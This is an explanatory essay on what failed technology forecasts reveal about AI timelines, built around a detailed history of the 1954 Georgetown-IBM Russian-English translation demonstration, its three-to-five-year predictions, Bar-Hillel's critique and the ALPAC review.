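# What failed technology forecasts can and cannot tell us, from the 1954 Georgetown translation promise to AI timelines

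## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Technology forecasting means predicting when a machine or method that does not yet exist will be developed, or when people will start using it. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have made such forecasts since the 1950s, and many of the events they predicted did not happen by the dates they gave. According to *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), overconfident predictions about AI are "as old as the field itself".

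Some people use that record to argue that because experts wrongly promised a breakthrough within a few years, their promises of another one now deserve less trust. Jeffrey Funk and Gary Smith, two business professors, made this argument in a 2021 essay for Slate, which The Wire Science reprinted. They begin with the 1954 prediction, by a team from Georgetown University and IBM, that computers would master translation in three to five years, then go through later promises about thinking machines, medical software and driverless cars. They conclude that the failures are a reason to be realistic about AI, not to give up on it.

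Some of the forecasts that Funk and Smith cite as examples had not yet come due when they wrote in 2021. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level computers for 2029, and the consultancy PwC had estimated what AI would add to economic output by 2030. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had encountered the same argument and set out to check it. After doing so, he was unwilling to draw strong conclusions from the pattern of past dates, partly because of how people had collected them.

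### What the argument might establish

Discounting a forecast can mean giving its stated date little weight, concluding that the change will not come soon, or concluding that the true date is later by an amount that past errors reveal, as when someone says that experts always promise ten years and it always takes thirty. People switch between these meanings without noticing, but the evidence for each is different.

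To show that a stated date deserves little weight, one needs evidence that such dates have carried little information. Armstrong and Sotala found such evidence in 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The experts contradicted one another considerably, and their predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed. A reader who disregards a worthless date is left with whatever she believed before she heard it, and she has no reason yet to move to a later one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) draws the same limited conclusion. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a machine that can do most of the work people do.) It argues from the "underwhelming track record" of AI forecasters that dates are uncertain, not that AGI will come late.

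Using failed forecasts to argue that the change will not come soon requires evidence that experts mostly err by predicting things too early. That evidence has to cover the promises that people kept and the cases where experts said a thing could not be done, as well as the broken promises. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) gives examples of two kinds of failure, citing experts who declared flight and spaceflight impossible and experts who promised self-driving cars in 1958 and again in 2016. Both kinds show that experts misjudge technology, but only the broken promises suggest that it arrives later than they expect. A critic can also argue from the technology itself, by naming an unsolved problem and showing why it will take long to solve. The critic may well be right, but that argument does not depend on the failed promise of 1954.

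Estimating the true date from past errors requires the most evidence: many comparable forecasts, a known delay for each, and a stable relation between the time promised and the time that passed. The most common prediction in Armstrong and Sotala's database puts AI 15 to 25 years in the future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and researchers checked, describes this as a "moving horizon": forecasters name about the same distance whenever they are asked. The report notes that this finding rests on a limited dataset. If it is true, no single correction works for every forecast. Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2045. Someone who said "twenty years" in 1965 should have multiplied by four, and someone who said it in 2005 should have multiplied by two.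 Forecasts that are still unfulfilled also have no final delay yet, and leaving them out makes the average delay too short.

Correcting a forecaster's date is also somewhat at odds with ignoring it, because if a known factor turns her date into the right one, her date was informative.

### The terms, and one forecast to try them on

A *forecast* is a statement about whether or when something will happen. Suppose that in January 2021 the head of a robotics company announces "a useful household robot within five years". The *promised interval* is the time the forecaster said it would take to solve the problem, here five years. The *realised interval* is the time it did take, under a stated definition of "solved". If "solved" means that the robot is on sale, and it goes on sale in January 2033, the realised interval is twelve years.

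Most of the difficulty comes from that reading of "solved." A *resolution criterion* is the written test that decides whether a forecast came true, such as "By 31 January 2026 an American shop sells, for less than $5,000, a robot that can load the dishwasher in a house it has never entered before." The company head gave no such test, so whether his forecast is judged true depends on who supplies one.

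If the robot only has to do one chore unaided, the forecast was true before the company head made it, because robot vacuum cleaners had been on sale for years. One company that the roboticist Rodney Brooks founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. If the robot must find its way around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, the forecast failed. Brooks wrote in mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, that nobody had demonstrated this even in a laboratory. If the robot folds the laundry but a remote operator takes over at difficult moments, the company head will claim success and his critics will reject the claim.

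Brooks has had this sort of dispute over his own forecasts. When he wrote about flying cars in 2018, he meant vehicles that can both drive on roads and fly. People now also use the name for electric helicopters without wheels, but he keeps to his original meaning. He scores his own forecasts, and most of them say that something will not happen before a given year, so the stricter definition tends to favour him.

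Real forecasts are often no better worded than the invented one. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* quotes a 1964 forecast that automation would advance by 2000 "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear how many services count as "many", or whether a program that plays excellent chess and does nothing else has a high IQ. Another 1964 forecast was that a central store of data with "wide access" would appear between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of users. By contrast, anyone with the measurements can check a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000.

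When a forecast is loosely worded, people tend to unconsciously revise their memory of it so that they turn out to have been right. *AI prediction case study 1*, an essay on the plans of the first AI researchers, therefore recommends going by the words written at the time and ignoring the forecaster's later clarifications.

The remaining terms are used to compare cases. A *reference class* is the set of past cases with which someone compares a new one. For the household robot, it might be all the robots that start-ups have announced, or all domestic appliances since 1950. A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in the reference class, so if 4 of 20 announced robots reached the shops on time, the base rate of on-time delivery is 20 percent. An investor who expects the next robot to be late because most of those 20 were is taking the *outside view*, which means forecasting from the base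 rate. The *inside view* is a forecast from the details of the case, such as an engineer makes when she adds up the months her team needs for the gripper, the software and the safety tests.

The argument from failed forecasts takes the outside view, so it depends heavily on which forecasts belong in the reference class. Anyone who cites the 1954 translation promise against an AI forecast made in 2026 is putting both in one class and needs to explain what they have in common. Both came from experts in computing, but that may not be enough, since the methods, funding and amount of evidence behind them may differ. A narrower class that accounts for these differences will contain fewer cases.

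*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance to each of ten events is well calibrated if about seven of them occur. Nobody can check calibration without stated probabilities. As Open Philanthropy points out, a forecaster whose predictions come true half the time has done poorly if she was 90 percent sure of each, and very well if she was 50 percent sure. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing anything useful. Someone who gives a 50 percent chance to heads on every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but can tell you nothing about the next toss.

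*Selection bias* is distortion that arises when the collected cases are not typical of all cases. A list of famous failures, for instance, omits the promises that engineers kept and everybody forgot. Writers often choose old forecasts that support their own view of long-range forecasting, listing ones that look prescient if they believe in it and ones that look absurd if they doubt it. More careful collections can also be biased. Of 65 published AI forecasts that Muehlhauser examined, 18 came from one close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s and 23 from a single interviewer's series of 2011 and 2012. He also thought it possible that most early AI scientists expected slow progress and had less motive to write about it. In that case, the dates published in that period would tend to be earlier than most of the field expected.

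### Demonstration, product, adoption

A *demonstration* shows that something can work under conditions its builders choose. A *usable product* works for people who did not build it, in places nobody has prepared for it. *Wide adoption* means that a large share of the people who could use the technology do use it. Years can separate these stages, and a forecast is hard to judge if it doesn't specify which one is meant. For a robot that can get around an ordinary home, Brooks predicted a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. The first and last of these dates are nine years apart, and none of them is for wide adoption.

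*Transformative technological change* is a change in technology large enough to alter how most of an economy or society works, on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Powered machinery in factories brought about such a change. Adoption alone is not enough, since millions of people have bought robot vacuum cleaners without changing how most of an economy or society works.

In August 2026, Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* gave rough durations for the whole sequence. A new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically needs twenty years or more to spread, and hardware needs longer. Technologies that reshaped the world economy did so after more than fifty years of continuous large-scale use. Publicity moves much faster, and in his view it leads people who hear of a research result to expect the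 economic effect within a few years. One of his examples is the operating system Unix, which Bell Labs began to develop in 1969. A free version, Linux, followed in 1991, and Microsoft adopted it only in 2012.

These durations come from examples that he picked, so they are also open to the charge of selection bias. Sarma and colleagues contrast ChatGPT, which had 100 million users within two months of its launch, with electricity in American factories, which raised productivity only two to four decades after it was first adopted. They also suggest that a sufficiently capable AI system might speed up its own deployment. When a reader suggested to Brooks that the cycles were getting shorter, he replied that people had thought so in every one of his examples. The question remains unsettled, partly because signing up for a chatbot is a different kind of adoption from rebuilding a business around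 one.

Sarma and colleagues observe that computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will first exist, while economists forecast when it will change the economy. A researcher who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. Confusing these stages can also spoil the scoring of old forecasts. An engineer who sees a demonstration and promises wide adoption in five years will probably have set the date too early. But a critic who judges a forecast of a demonstration by the date of wide adoption will find decades of error where there may have been none. The realised interval has to end at the stage the forecaster named. If the forecaster named no stage, there may be two or three realised intervals, each correct under a different reading of the forecast.

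### The cases

Most of the dispute draws on a few episodes. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating Russian sentences, and a predicted date for practical machine translation (computer translation between human languages) followed. Between 1957 and 1973 the first AI researchers predicted when machines would win at chess or equal a person in general intelligence. Physicists have been forecasting electricity from nuclear fusion, the reaction that powers the sun, since 1955, and companies have been naming years for self-driving cars since 2012. In contrast, some experts said "never" or "not for many years" about flight, nuclear energy and the board game Go. Since 2016 some AI forecasts have included probabilities, which allow some test of calibration. A few research teams have also collected and scored many old technology forecasts, which at least makes the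 answer depend less on the stories people happen to remember.

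## The Georgetown-IBM demonstration and what was promised in 1954

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, a typist who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and a computer printed English translations within seconds. IBM's *701 Translator* (1954), the press release for the event, reported more than sixty sentences. The New York Times ran the story on its front page the next morning. Most readers had probably never heard of a computer doing anything except arithmetic. The same press release contains the prediction that critics of AI forecasts still cite.

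### From the MIT conference to a public experiment

Léon Dostert, who directed the language institute at Georgetown University, came to machine translation from interpreting. He had set up simultaneous interpretation for the Nuremberg war crimes trial, which many people had thought unworkable, and then for the United Nations. IBM donated the equipment both times, and Dostert had been a friend of its head, Thomas J. Watson, since the 1930s. John Hutchins gives these details in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the fullest history of the episode.

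The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held the first conference on machine translation in June 1952 and invited Dostert because of this experience. Two researchers had simulated a dictionary look-up with punched cards, two others had worked out on paper how a program might analyse German sentences, and most of the remaining talks were about what might be done in future. Dostert went as a sceptic. He had written a talk setting out his doubts but destroyed the script on the way there, according to Ornstein's *Mechanical Translation* (1955), published in Science. He left thinking that somebody ought to stop theorising and build something, even something very small. He later said he had wanted an experiment "limited in scope but significant in terms of broader implications".

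In early 1953 Dostert consulted linguists and engineers, who told him the idea was feasible, and he took it to Watson. Dostert headed the project with Cuthbert Hurd, who ran IBM's Applied Science division. Peter Sheridan, an IBM mathematician, wrote the program, and Paul Garvin, a Czech-born linguist at Georgetown, worked out the rules for translating Russian into English. They chose Russian because the American government wanted to know what Soviet scientists were publishing and few Americans could read it. According to *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (Plumb, 1954), Dostert and Garvin also said they chose Russian because it was so difficult that a system able to translate it could handle anything.

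### How the program worked

The computer was an IBM 701, a machine for numerical calculation that took up about as much floor space as a tennis court. Sheridan had no programming language, so he spent six months spelling out every step as an elementary operation such as adding, comparing or moving a number.

The dictionary had 250 entries, each a whole Russian word, a stem or an ending. Each entry had one or two English equivalents and up to three numeric tags. The typist punched a sentence in Roman letters, and the program looked up each word, taking the longest match. If the whole word was missing, the program could build it from a stem and an ending. It then went through the sentence from left to right, using the tags to decide which English equivalent to print and where.

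The first of an entry's three tags selected one of six rules. The program checked the other two tags when it applied the rules selected by neighbouring entries. One rule swapped two words, and another printed the first English equivalent. Under the other four, the program chose between two equivalents by checking the entry before or after for a particular tag. One of the two equivalents could be blank, which let the program drop a Russian ending that English does not need.

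IBM explained the swapping rule with the words *gyeneral mayor*, which English puts in the opposite order, as "major general". The linguists gave *gyeneral* the tag 21 and *mayor* the tag 110. When the program reached *mayor*, the 110 made it look back for a 21. It found one on *gyeneral*, so it printed the two translations in reverse. If there had been no 21, it would have kept the original order.

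None of the surviving sentences from the demonstration mentions a general. In the dictionary entries that Hutchins reprints, *tol* (TNT) carries the 21 tag and *pryigotovlyayut* ("they prepare") carries the 110, so *tol pryigotovlyayut* becomes "they prepare TNT". One rule could therefore handle both a military title and a verb with its object, which are grammatically unrelated, because the tags recorded only that two words had to change places.

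IBM's other example showed how the program chose between meanings. The Russian word *o* can mean "about" or "of", and after *nauka* ("science") the correct translation is "of". The entry for *o* listed "about" first and "of" second. Its tag, 141, made the program look back for either 241, which selected the first equivalent, or 242, which selected the second. *Nauka* carried 242, so the program printed "science of".

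This pair does occur in a surviving sentence, "The science of oxygen compounds constitutes an important section of chemistry", the rest of which shows how fragile the method was. The dictionary gave two equivalents for the verb, *yavlyayetsya*, "appears" and "constitutes", and the program again chose between them by checking the preceding word. That word is "compounds", but the subject of the sentence is "science". The program chose correctly only because "compounds" also carried a 242. Hutchins calls this "a bit of trickery" and expects that Garvin would have agreed.

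The same verb, *yavlyayetsya*, is translated as "appears" in "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning", where the name Vladimir carries the tag 241. The linguists had attached that tag to the name, regardless of the rest of the sentence. Russian can also use *yavlyayetsya* to say that someone is the director. If the dictionary had contained the word for "director", the program would have translated the verb in "Vladimir is the director" as "appears" instead of "is".

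### What prepared sentences could not show

IBM openly described the order of the work in its release. The linguists first wrote the Russian sentences, then worked out where to put the tags in the dictionary to produce the right English. Next they gave the sentences and instructions to officials in Washington who knew no Russian, and the officials produced the correct translations by following the instructions. IBM put the procedure on the computer only after that.

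The trial in Washington was a good test of whether the instructions were complete enough to follow without understanding them. It could not show whether they would work on sentences Garvin had not seen when he wrote them. The sentences, dictionary and rules had all been fitted to one another, and the dictionary contained only the words those sentences needed. Nobody tried an unseen text, and the program would have failed on a page from a Soviet chemistry journal, if only because most of the words would have been missing from its dictionary.

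Hutchins pieced together a list of 65 sentences, or 61 if near-duplicates count once. Garvin had published 49 of them in Russian in 1967, and Hutchins used the rules and the dictionary to work out their English translations. Another eleven come from the 1966 report of ALPAC, a committee that reviewed the field for its American funders, and the last five come from press reports of the time. In his grouping, 47 of the 65 use one of four verbs (prepare, obtain, produce and determine). Some of these sentences differ mainly in their nouns. Alcohol or starch is produced out of potatoes, the market determines the price of wheat, potatoes or crude oil, and demand determines the price of wheat or potatoes.

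The press printed only twelve of the sentences in total, and reporters preferred the few on general subjects, such as "International understanding constitutes an important factor in decision of political questions". Anyone who read that sentence and heard there were sixty more would naturally have imagined a much wider range than the machine had.

The sentences also lacked most of what makes translation hard. They contained no questions, negatives or subordinate clauses, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Russian has no words for "the" and "a", so a program has to work out where English needs them. Garvin used few articles and mostly wrote them into the dictionary entries. A Russian noun ending can correspond to several English prepositions, but Garvin gave each ending only the one he thought most common. No word had more than two possible translations, and the rules rarely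 depended on anything beyond the next word.

Some people have concluded that the demonstration was a fake. Members of the Georgetown group always denied it, pointing out that the program really ran and generated the output. Hutchins gives a more useful answer by separating the chemistry sentences from the others. If Garvin had added new substances to the dictionary, the program could have translated many more statements of the form "They obtain iron out of ore", so within that tiny area it was a real translation system. The sentences on general subjects depended on dictionary entries written for those sentences alone, and nobody could have extended the program's range by writing more entries of that kind.

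Three years later, in *Brief History Of Machine Translation Research* (1957), Dostert similarly admitted that the team had formulated a number of the operations "on an ad hoc basis". He also described a second experiment that some of his staff were preparing. They planned to translate an entire ordinary technical text, using general rules where they had them and improvised fixes elsewhere, and to mark which was which. An outsider could have learned much more from such an experiment by counting the fixes.

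The demonstration gave people some reason to be more confident that a machine could one day translate a whole book. Until then, all work on machine translation had been on paper or with punched cards, and the team showed that a commercial computer could manipulate language at all.

The demonstration was much weaker evidence that the method could translate a book. A capable linguist could have found tags for sixty sentences of his own choosing whether or not the method could ever handle one.

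Other researchers in the field, most of whom learned of the project from the newspapers, thought the publicity premature. Later audiences knew to ask for translations of other texts. At a conference in 1961, Ariadne Lukjanow, who had left the Georgetown project to found a company, showed excellent translations from Pravda. People in the audience offered other Russian texts, but the demonstrators refused them all.

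### Who predicted what

Dostert made his famous forecast to the scientists and government officials who had come to watch. He first cautioned that it was not yet possible to put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other. He then forecast "interlingual meaning conversion by electronic process in important functional areas of several languages", which he said "may well be an accomplished fact" in "five, perhaps three years".

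The promised interval therefore ended between January 1957 and January 1959. It is less clear what Dostert expected to exist by then. By "functional areas" he most likely meant technical fields, because elsewhere in the release he expected translation to begin with a separate dictionary for each technical subject and to reach everyday language later. He did not say how many fields or languages would be enough, how good the translations had to be, or whether a person could correct them. In 1955 he wrote that the output should consist of "clear, complete statements in intelligible language", perhaps with some revision of style. This gives a clearer way to judge the forecast, but he wrote it a year later. The forecast's "may well be" could also mean anything from an even chance to near certainty.

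Dostert also estimated, in IBM's release, that translating scientific and technical literature in general might take as many as one hundred rules. *It's all done by machine* (Ubell, 1954) reported 100 rules for 20,000 words. The demonstration had used six rules for 250 entries, so Dostert was assuming that the vocabulary could grow eightyfold while the rules grew about seventeenfold. He might have had linguistic reasons for this, but the experiment was no evidence for it because it had been run at only one size. By 1957 his staff had needed some 500 statements just to analyse Russian noun and verb endings. Those statements are not the same unit as the 1954 rules, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they give little reason to think the original estimate was too high.

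Someone had to punch every sentence onto cards to get it into the computer, which was slow. In a separate forecast, Dostert told reporters that machines able to read printed text would take over this work in "possibly three to five years".

Plumb reported Hurd as saying that IBM would now design a computer specially for translation. Hurd expected to have it in three to five years, by which time the Georgetown linguists thought they could "complete" the language side of the system. His date thus depended on the linguists' progress. Completing the language side is also a bigger promise than Dostert's own, which was only to cover some important areas. But "complete" comes from a reporter's paraphrase, and it is hard to know whether anyone at Georgetown would have put it that way.

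Sheridan made the strongest claims. The Globe and Mail's *Electronic Translations Possible in Five Years* (1954) carried an agency interview with him from 11 February, five weeks after the demonstration. He said that scientists could perfect a machine for translating whole Russian books in three to five years if they started at once. He thought that with 60,000 dictionary entries and 60 to 100 rules, a computer could "take a whole area of technical literature and translate freely", which Dostert had said was not yet possible.

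Sheridan was more realistic about the 701 itself. Hurd had told reporters that its memory could hold roughly a million five-letter words. Sheridan thought it could "learn" about 500 words of Russian, and that anything more would require another machine. The published details support him. According to Ornstein, the 250 entries filled about 6,000 locations on the magnetic drums, which had 8,192 according to Hutchins. Hurd may have been counting magnetic tape, which the 701 could also use.

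A translation program, a text reader, a special computer and a book-translating machine were all forecast to be three to five years away. Hurd's date and Georgetown's were explicitly linked, so the team may have been working from a common plan. They may also have been using "three to five years" loosely, to mean that something was neither ready nor far off. None of the published forecasts included a schedule of tasks from which the figure could be derived.

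### How the promise changed in the retelling

People who cite the episode today often overstate Dostert's forecast, saying that the researchers expected machine translation to be "a solved problem" within three to five years. Funk and Smith's similar version is that computers would master translation in that time. Both versions turn his "may well be" into a plain prediction and "important functional areas" into the whole of translation, and they leave out his caveat about the book.

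Still, these versions are close to what the public heard in 1954. Sheridan did promise whole books. Ubell wrote that the scientists hoped machines would be "freely translating all languages" within a few years, and a Christian Science Monitor report that Hutchins quotes attributed much the same expectation to IBM and Georgetown. The modern paraphrase is wrong to attribute the bolder claims of colleagues and reporters to one man who had spoken cautiously. Ubell also wrote that the machine would eventually handle "She taxied her plane on the apron and then went home to do housework". No other newspaper mentioned this, and Hutchins suspects that Ubell made it up.

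In May 1954, Canadian Machinery and Manufacturing News (1954) repeated Hurd's forecast that the special computer should be ready within three to five years, but left out his condition that Georgetown finish its work. Schweisheimer (1955) printed nearly the same sentences in the magazine Mechanical World in December 1955, although Ornstein had reported two months earlier only that IBM was "considering" such a machine. A reader who took Schweisheimer's "three to five years" at face value would have expected the machine between the end of 1958 and the end of 1960, almost two years later than Hurd had said, even though nobody had made a new forecast. A technology can seem to stay the same number of years away when writers copy an old forecast without subtracting the time that has passed.

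Reporters covered the predicted dates more widely than the evidence of difficulty. Near the end of its release, IBM disclosed that handling even a small segment of two languages had taken two and a half times as many computer instructions as simulating the flight of a guided missile. Few reporters mentioned this. Ornstein repeated the comparison, citing an earlier magazine article, but wrote that translation needed only "as many" instructions as the missile simulation.

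Some commentators recognized the system's limits early. The Christian Science Monitor's *A Translating Machine* (1954), an editorial published within a week of the event, pointed out that 250 words were far fewer than the several hundred thousand in a language. Even a newsreel script, *Electronic "Brain" Translates Russian to English* (1954), told cinema audiences that the machine could not translate a book. Ornstein complained in 1955 that the publicity had given the impression that the problems "had largely been solved". He thought an acceptable machine translation of a Russian scientific book was still distant, and that satisfactory translation of fiction might never come.

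Dostert called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew a powered aeroplane in 1903. The comparison implied that his system was primitive but would lead to great advances. The New York Herald Tribune's *Electronic Linguistics* (1954) took it up enthusiastically, urging readers to consider how far the aeroplane had come in fifty years. Nobody seems to have noticed that this was much longer than the five years forecast for machine translation.

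### The search for money

Hutchins believes that attracting funds for research at Georgetown probably mattered more to Dostert than the experiment itself. Some circumstantial evidence supports this. The 1952 conference had ended with a discussion of where to find money, and a Defense Department official there expected his department and other agencies to provide some. Government officials were in the audience in New York, and Dostert told them that the value of the work to the national interest, in defence or in peace, was "readily seen". IBM also stood to gain, since it had put the 701 on the market the previous April.

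But Hutchins is making a judgement about motive when he writes "probably". Dostert's published reason was that a practical trial would achieve more than further theory, and his conversion in 1952 suggests that he meant it. He may well have been both sincere and looking for a grant, and either motive would have led him to say much the same things that afternoon.

The timing of the funding is better documented, though the accounts conflict. In his long history, Hutchins describes funding from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), whose director was a friend of Dostert's, as the "immediate result" of the demonstration. The CIA sent the money through the National Science Foundation, at first about $400,000 over three years and later nearly $1.5 million. But in his slides, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, Hutchins writes that the CIA did not pay until 1956, and that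 Soviet research was a factor. Dostert's account fits the later date. He recalled in 1957 that work at Georgetown had continued "on a very limited scale" until the foundation made a substantial grant in June 1956. He also connected the renewed American support with a Soviet announcement that year that a computer in Moscow had translated English into Russian.

The full-scale project, with more than twenty researchers, began only in the autumn of 1956, a few months before the earlier of Dostert's two dates and a little over two years before the later one. Unlike Sheridan, Dostert had not made an immediate start an explicit condition, so his forecast as worded ran from January 1954. A defender could reasonably argue, though, that he had been forecasting what a properly funded team would achieve. Counting from the autumn of 1956 would move his deadline to between late 1959 and late 1961.

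## What became of machine translation after the promise

The American government was slow to pay for machine translation after the demonstration, then spent heavily. The first Georgetown grant listed in *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of the review committee ALPAC, is dated 29 June 1956, which supports Dostert's memory of when serious work began. By the time the grants ended in 1963, Georgetown had received about $1.7 million. The committee put all American spending on the field at $19.8 million, nearly half of it from the Air Force. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks $12–13 million is more accurate for translation research in the United States, because the total includes other linguistics and because much of the Air Force money probably paid for computer equipment.

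Both dates in Dostert's forecast passed before most of this money had been spent. In 1957, the earlier date, Dostert wrote that the field was "still barely past the threshold". The later date was January 1959. According to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, a year later there was still no translation centre in operation, or even planned, in which computers did part of the work. Bar-Hillel had also come to think that the field was pursuing the wrong goal.

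### "The box was in the pen"

MIT hired Bar-Hillel in 1951 to survey the prospects for machine translation. Hutchins counts this as the first appointment of a machine translation researcher. In 1952 Bar-Hillel convened the conference at which Dostert changed his mind. In February 1959 he finished his *Report on the State of Machine Translation* for the US Navy's research office, in which he called it unreasonable to aim for fully automatic, high-quality translation. He used "high-quality" to mean the standard of a qualified human translator and "fully automatic" to mean that nobody corrected the output.

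*A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) sets out the argument most compactly. A child named John has been looking for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play. Any English reader picks the enclosure without noticing the ambiguity, but a translator into most other languages has to choose between two words.

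Grammar doesn't help, because both meanings of "pen" are nouns and fit the sentence equally well. Readers choose between them by knowing roughly how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are. Computers in 1960 had no such knowledge. A programmer could write a special rule for this sentence, much as the Georgetown linguists had tagged the name Vladimir, but the rule would fail on the next example. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could do better.

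Bar-Hillel then answered an argument from Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research. Weaver had argued that anyone who sees enough words on either side of an ambiguous word can settle its meaning. Bar-Hillel agreed that intelligent readers can do this, because they bring their knowledge to those words, but said that a program that merely checked which words were nearby could not. Such a program might learn to translate "pen" as the writing instrument whenever "inkstand" appeared, and so translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly. It would then get "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong, because the same words appear but "pen" now means an enclosure.

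His colleagues usually replied instead that the machine should be given the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel said that this would take a "universal encyclopedia" and called the idea "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them all, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw the right inferences at the right time.

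He conceded that such sentences might be rare and that a whole scientific article might contain none. But as long as they sometimes turned up, anyone who promised human quality would need a human editor.

He also warned against judging progress by how much ambiguity a program had removed. Suppose the twenty words of a Russian sentence have two English equivalents each on average, which gives tens of thousands of possible renderings. A program that settles sixteen words and leaves three options for each of the other four has cut the number to 81. Those four words are the hard ones, so the program is further from success than the reduction suggests. He expected the last 20 percent of the work to take many times the effort of the first 80, and a few percent to stay beyond "every conceivable effort".

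Bar-Hillel claimed that this kind of translation would not arrive in the foreseeable future, and he supported this well by showing that it needed something nobody knew how to build. He also made the much stronger claim that no imaginable program could do it, which his example of the chairs does not establish. The example shows that people could never write down everything a translator knows, but a machine might acquire the knowledge in some other way. Bar Hillel (1959), an earlier version of the argument, even listed "machines that will learn to translate" among the problems worth studying. His practical complaint was that researchers were holding out for perfect translation when a machine and an editor together could soon have saved translators' time.

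Anthony Oettinger of Harvard, who had worked on machine translation, accepted the main points of the critique in a 1963 paper, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus soon used it against AI research in general. Jerome Wiesner, who had directed the MIT laboratory where Bar-Hillel worked, disagreed. See (1964) quotes him as saying that a machine should be able to translate and that "the difficulty is man's, not the machine's", because people did not understand language well enough to give the instructions.

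### The first systems in use

The Georgetown group tried to produce useful translations in 1962 and had to bring in human editors. Producing the edited text took slightly longer than ordinary translation and cost more. The project lost its funding the next year, but by then it had installed its system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and at a laboratory in Ispra, Italy, run by Euratom, the European atomic energy organisation. Bozena Henisz-Dostert, who had worked at Georgetown, later surveyed the scientists who used these translations and found most of them satisfied. These scientists had kept asking for machine translations, so they were probably easier to please than the average scientist.

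ALPAC printed a sample of the Ispra system's translation of a Russian article on space biology. The Russian for guinea pigs literally means "little sea pigs", and the system translated it as "the maritime piglets". It left other words, including the one for rats, in Russian.

The Air Force had a larger operation at a base in Ohio, which became fully operational in February 1964. By that summer it was translating about 100,000 Russian words a day, and editors then corrected the translations. Its computer turned cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics", because Russian uses one word for both cell and cage and another for both tissue and fabric. A separate dictionary for biology, of the kind Dostert had proposed in 1954, would have prevented that mistake. Bar-Hillel thought such dictionaries were effective but risky, because when a word had an unusual meaning, the translation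 would look sensible but be wrong, and the editor might not catch it.

People outside the field were still optimistic. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) described a RAND exercise in which 82 people answered rounds of questionnaires about the future. The participants did not meet, but after each round they saw a summary of the group's answers and could revise their own, a procedure called the Delphi method. The report gave the median year by which participants thought an event had an even chance of happening.

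The panel on scientific breakthroughs listed 31 developments in order of their median predicted dates. "Automated language translators" came fourth, ahead of reliable weather forecasts, which had a median of 1975, so the panel presumably expected translators by then. A second panel, on automation, placed an automatic translator with "correct grammar" tenth of 25. The difference in wording matters because the Air Force machine was already an automated translator of a sort when the study came out, while a program that reliably produced correct grammar was about half a century away.

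### What ALPAC measured

By then, the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had asked for an outside opinion. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee first met in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, with Oettinger among its members. The committee defined machine translation as translation by computer without human editing, and asked mainly whether the work would save the government money or meet a need.

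One member, the psychologist John Carroll, compared three human and three machine translations of a Russian book about machines and thought. He drew 144 sentences at random and had 18 Harvard students who knew no Russian rate the English versions from 1 (hopeless) to 9 (perfectly clear). No student saw two versions of the same sentence. The human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant the reader could work out the general idea "only after considerable study". Eighteen people who read scientific Russian ranked the translations much the same way.

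A separate study tested how well people understood translations. In physics, readers of raw machine output were 10 percent less accurate and 21 percent slower than readers of human translations, and scored 29 percent lower on comprehension. Editing the machine output reduced these differences but did not eliminate them.

The committee also asked 23 translators to translate one passage and correct a machine translation of another. Eight found correcting harder, eight found it easier, and six saw little difference. The four fastest translators all worked more slowly when correcting, while one of the slowest doubled in speed. Hutchins points out that the committee nevertheless stressed the negative side in its main text, quoting at length a translator who disliked the work.

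ALPAC then calculated whether unedited output could pay for itself. A thousand Russian words cost $21.60 to translate by hand through the government's cheapest service and $7.63 by machine, a saving of $13.97. But the machine version took about five minutes longer to read, and five minutes of a reader's time cost 80 cents. The saving from N readers was therefore

$13.97 − $0.80 × N,

which turns into a loss at the eighteenth reader. One agency routinely sent out 175 copies of most translations. If somebody read every copy, the machine would lose about $126 on each thousand words. The sum is only as good as that assumption, though, and few offices read everything they receive.

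There was also no shortage of translators. The government's cheapest service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in a typical month.

ALPAC concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". It thought a sudden success very unlikely but did not rule one out. It quoted Victor Yngve, who led the work at MIT. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, but said it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would gain the necessary knowledge.

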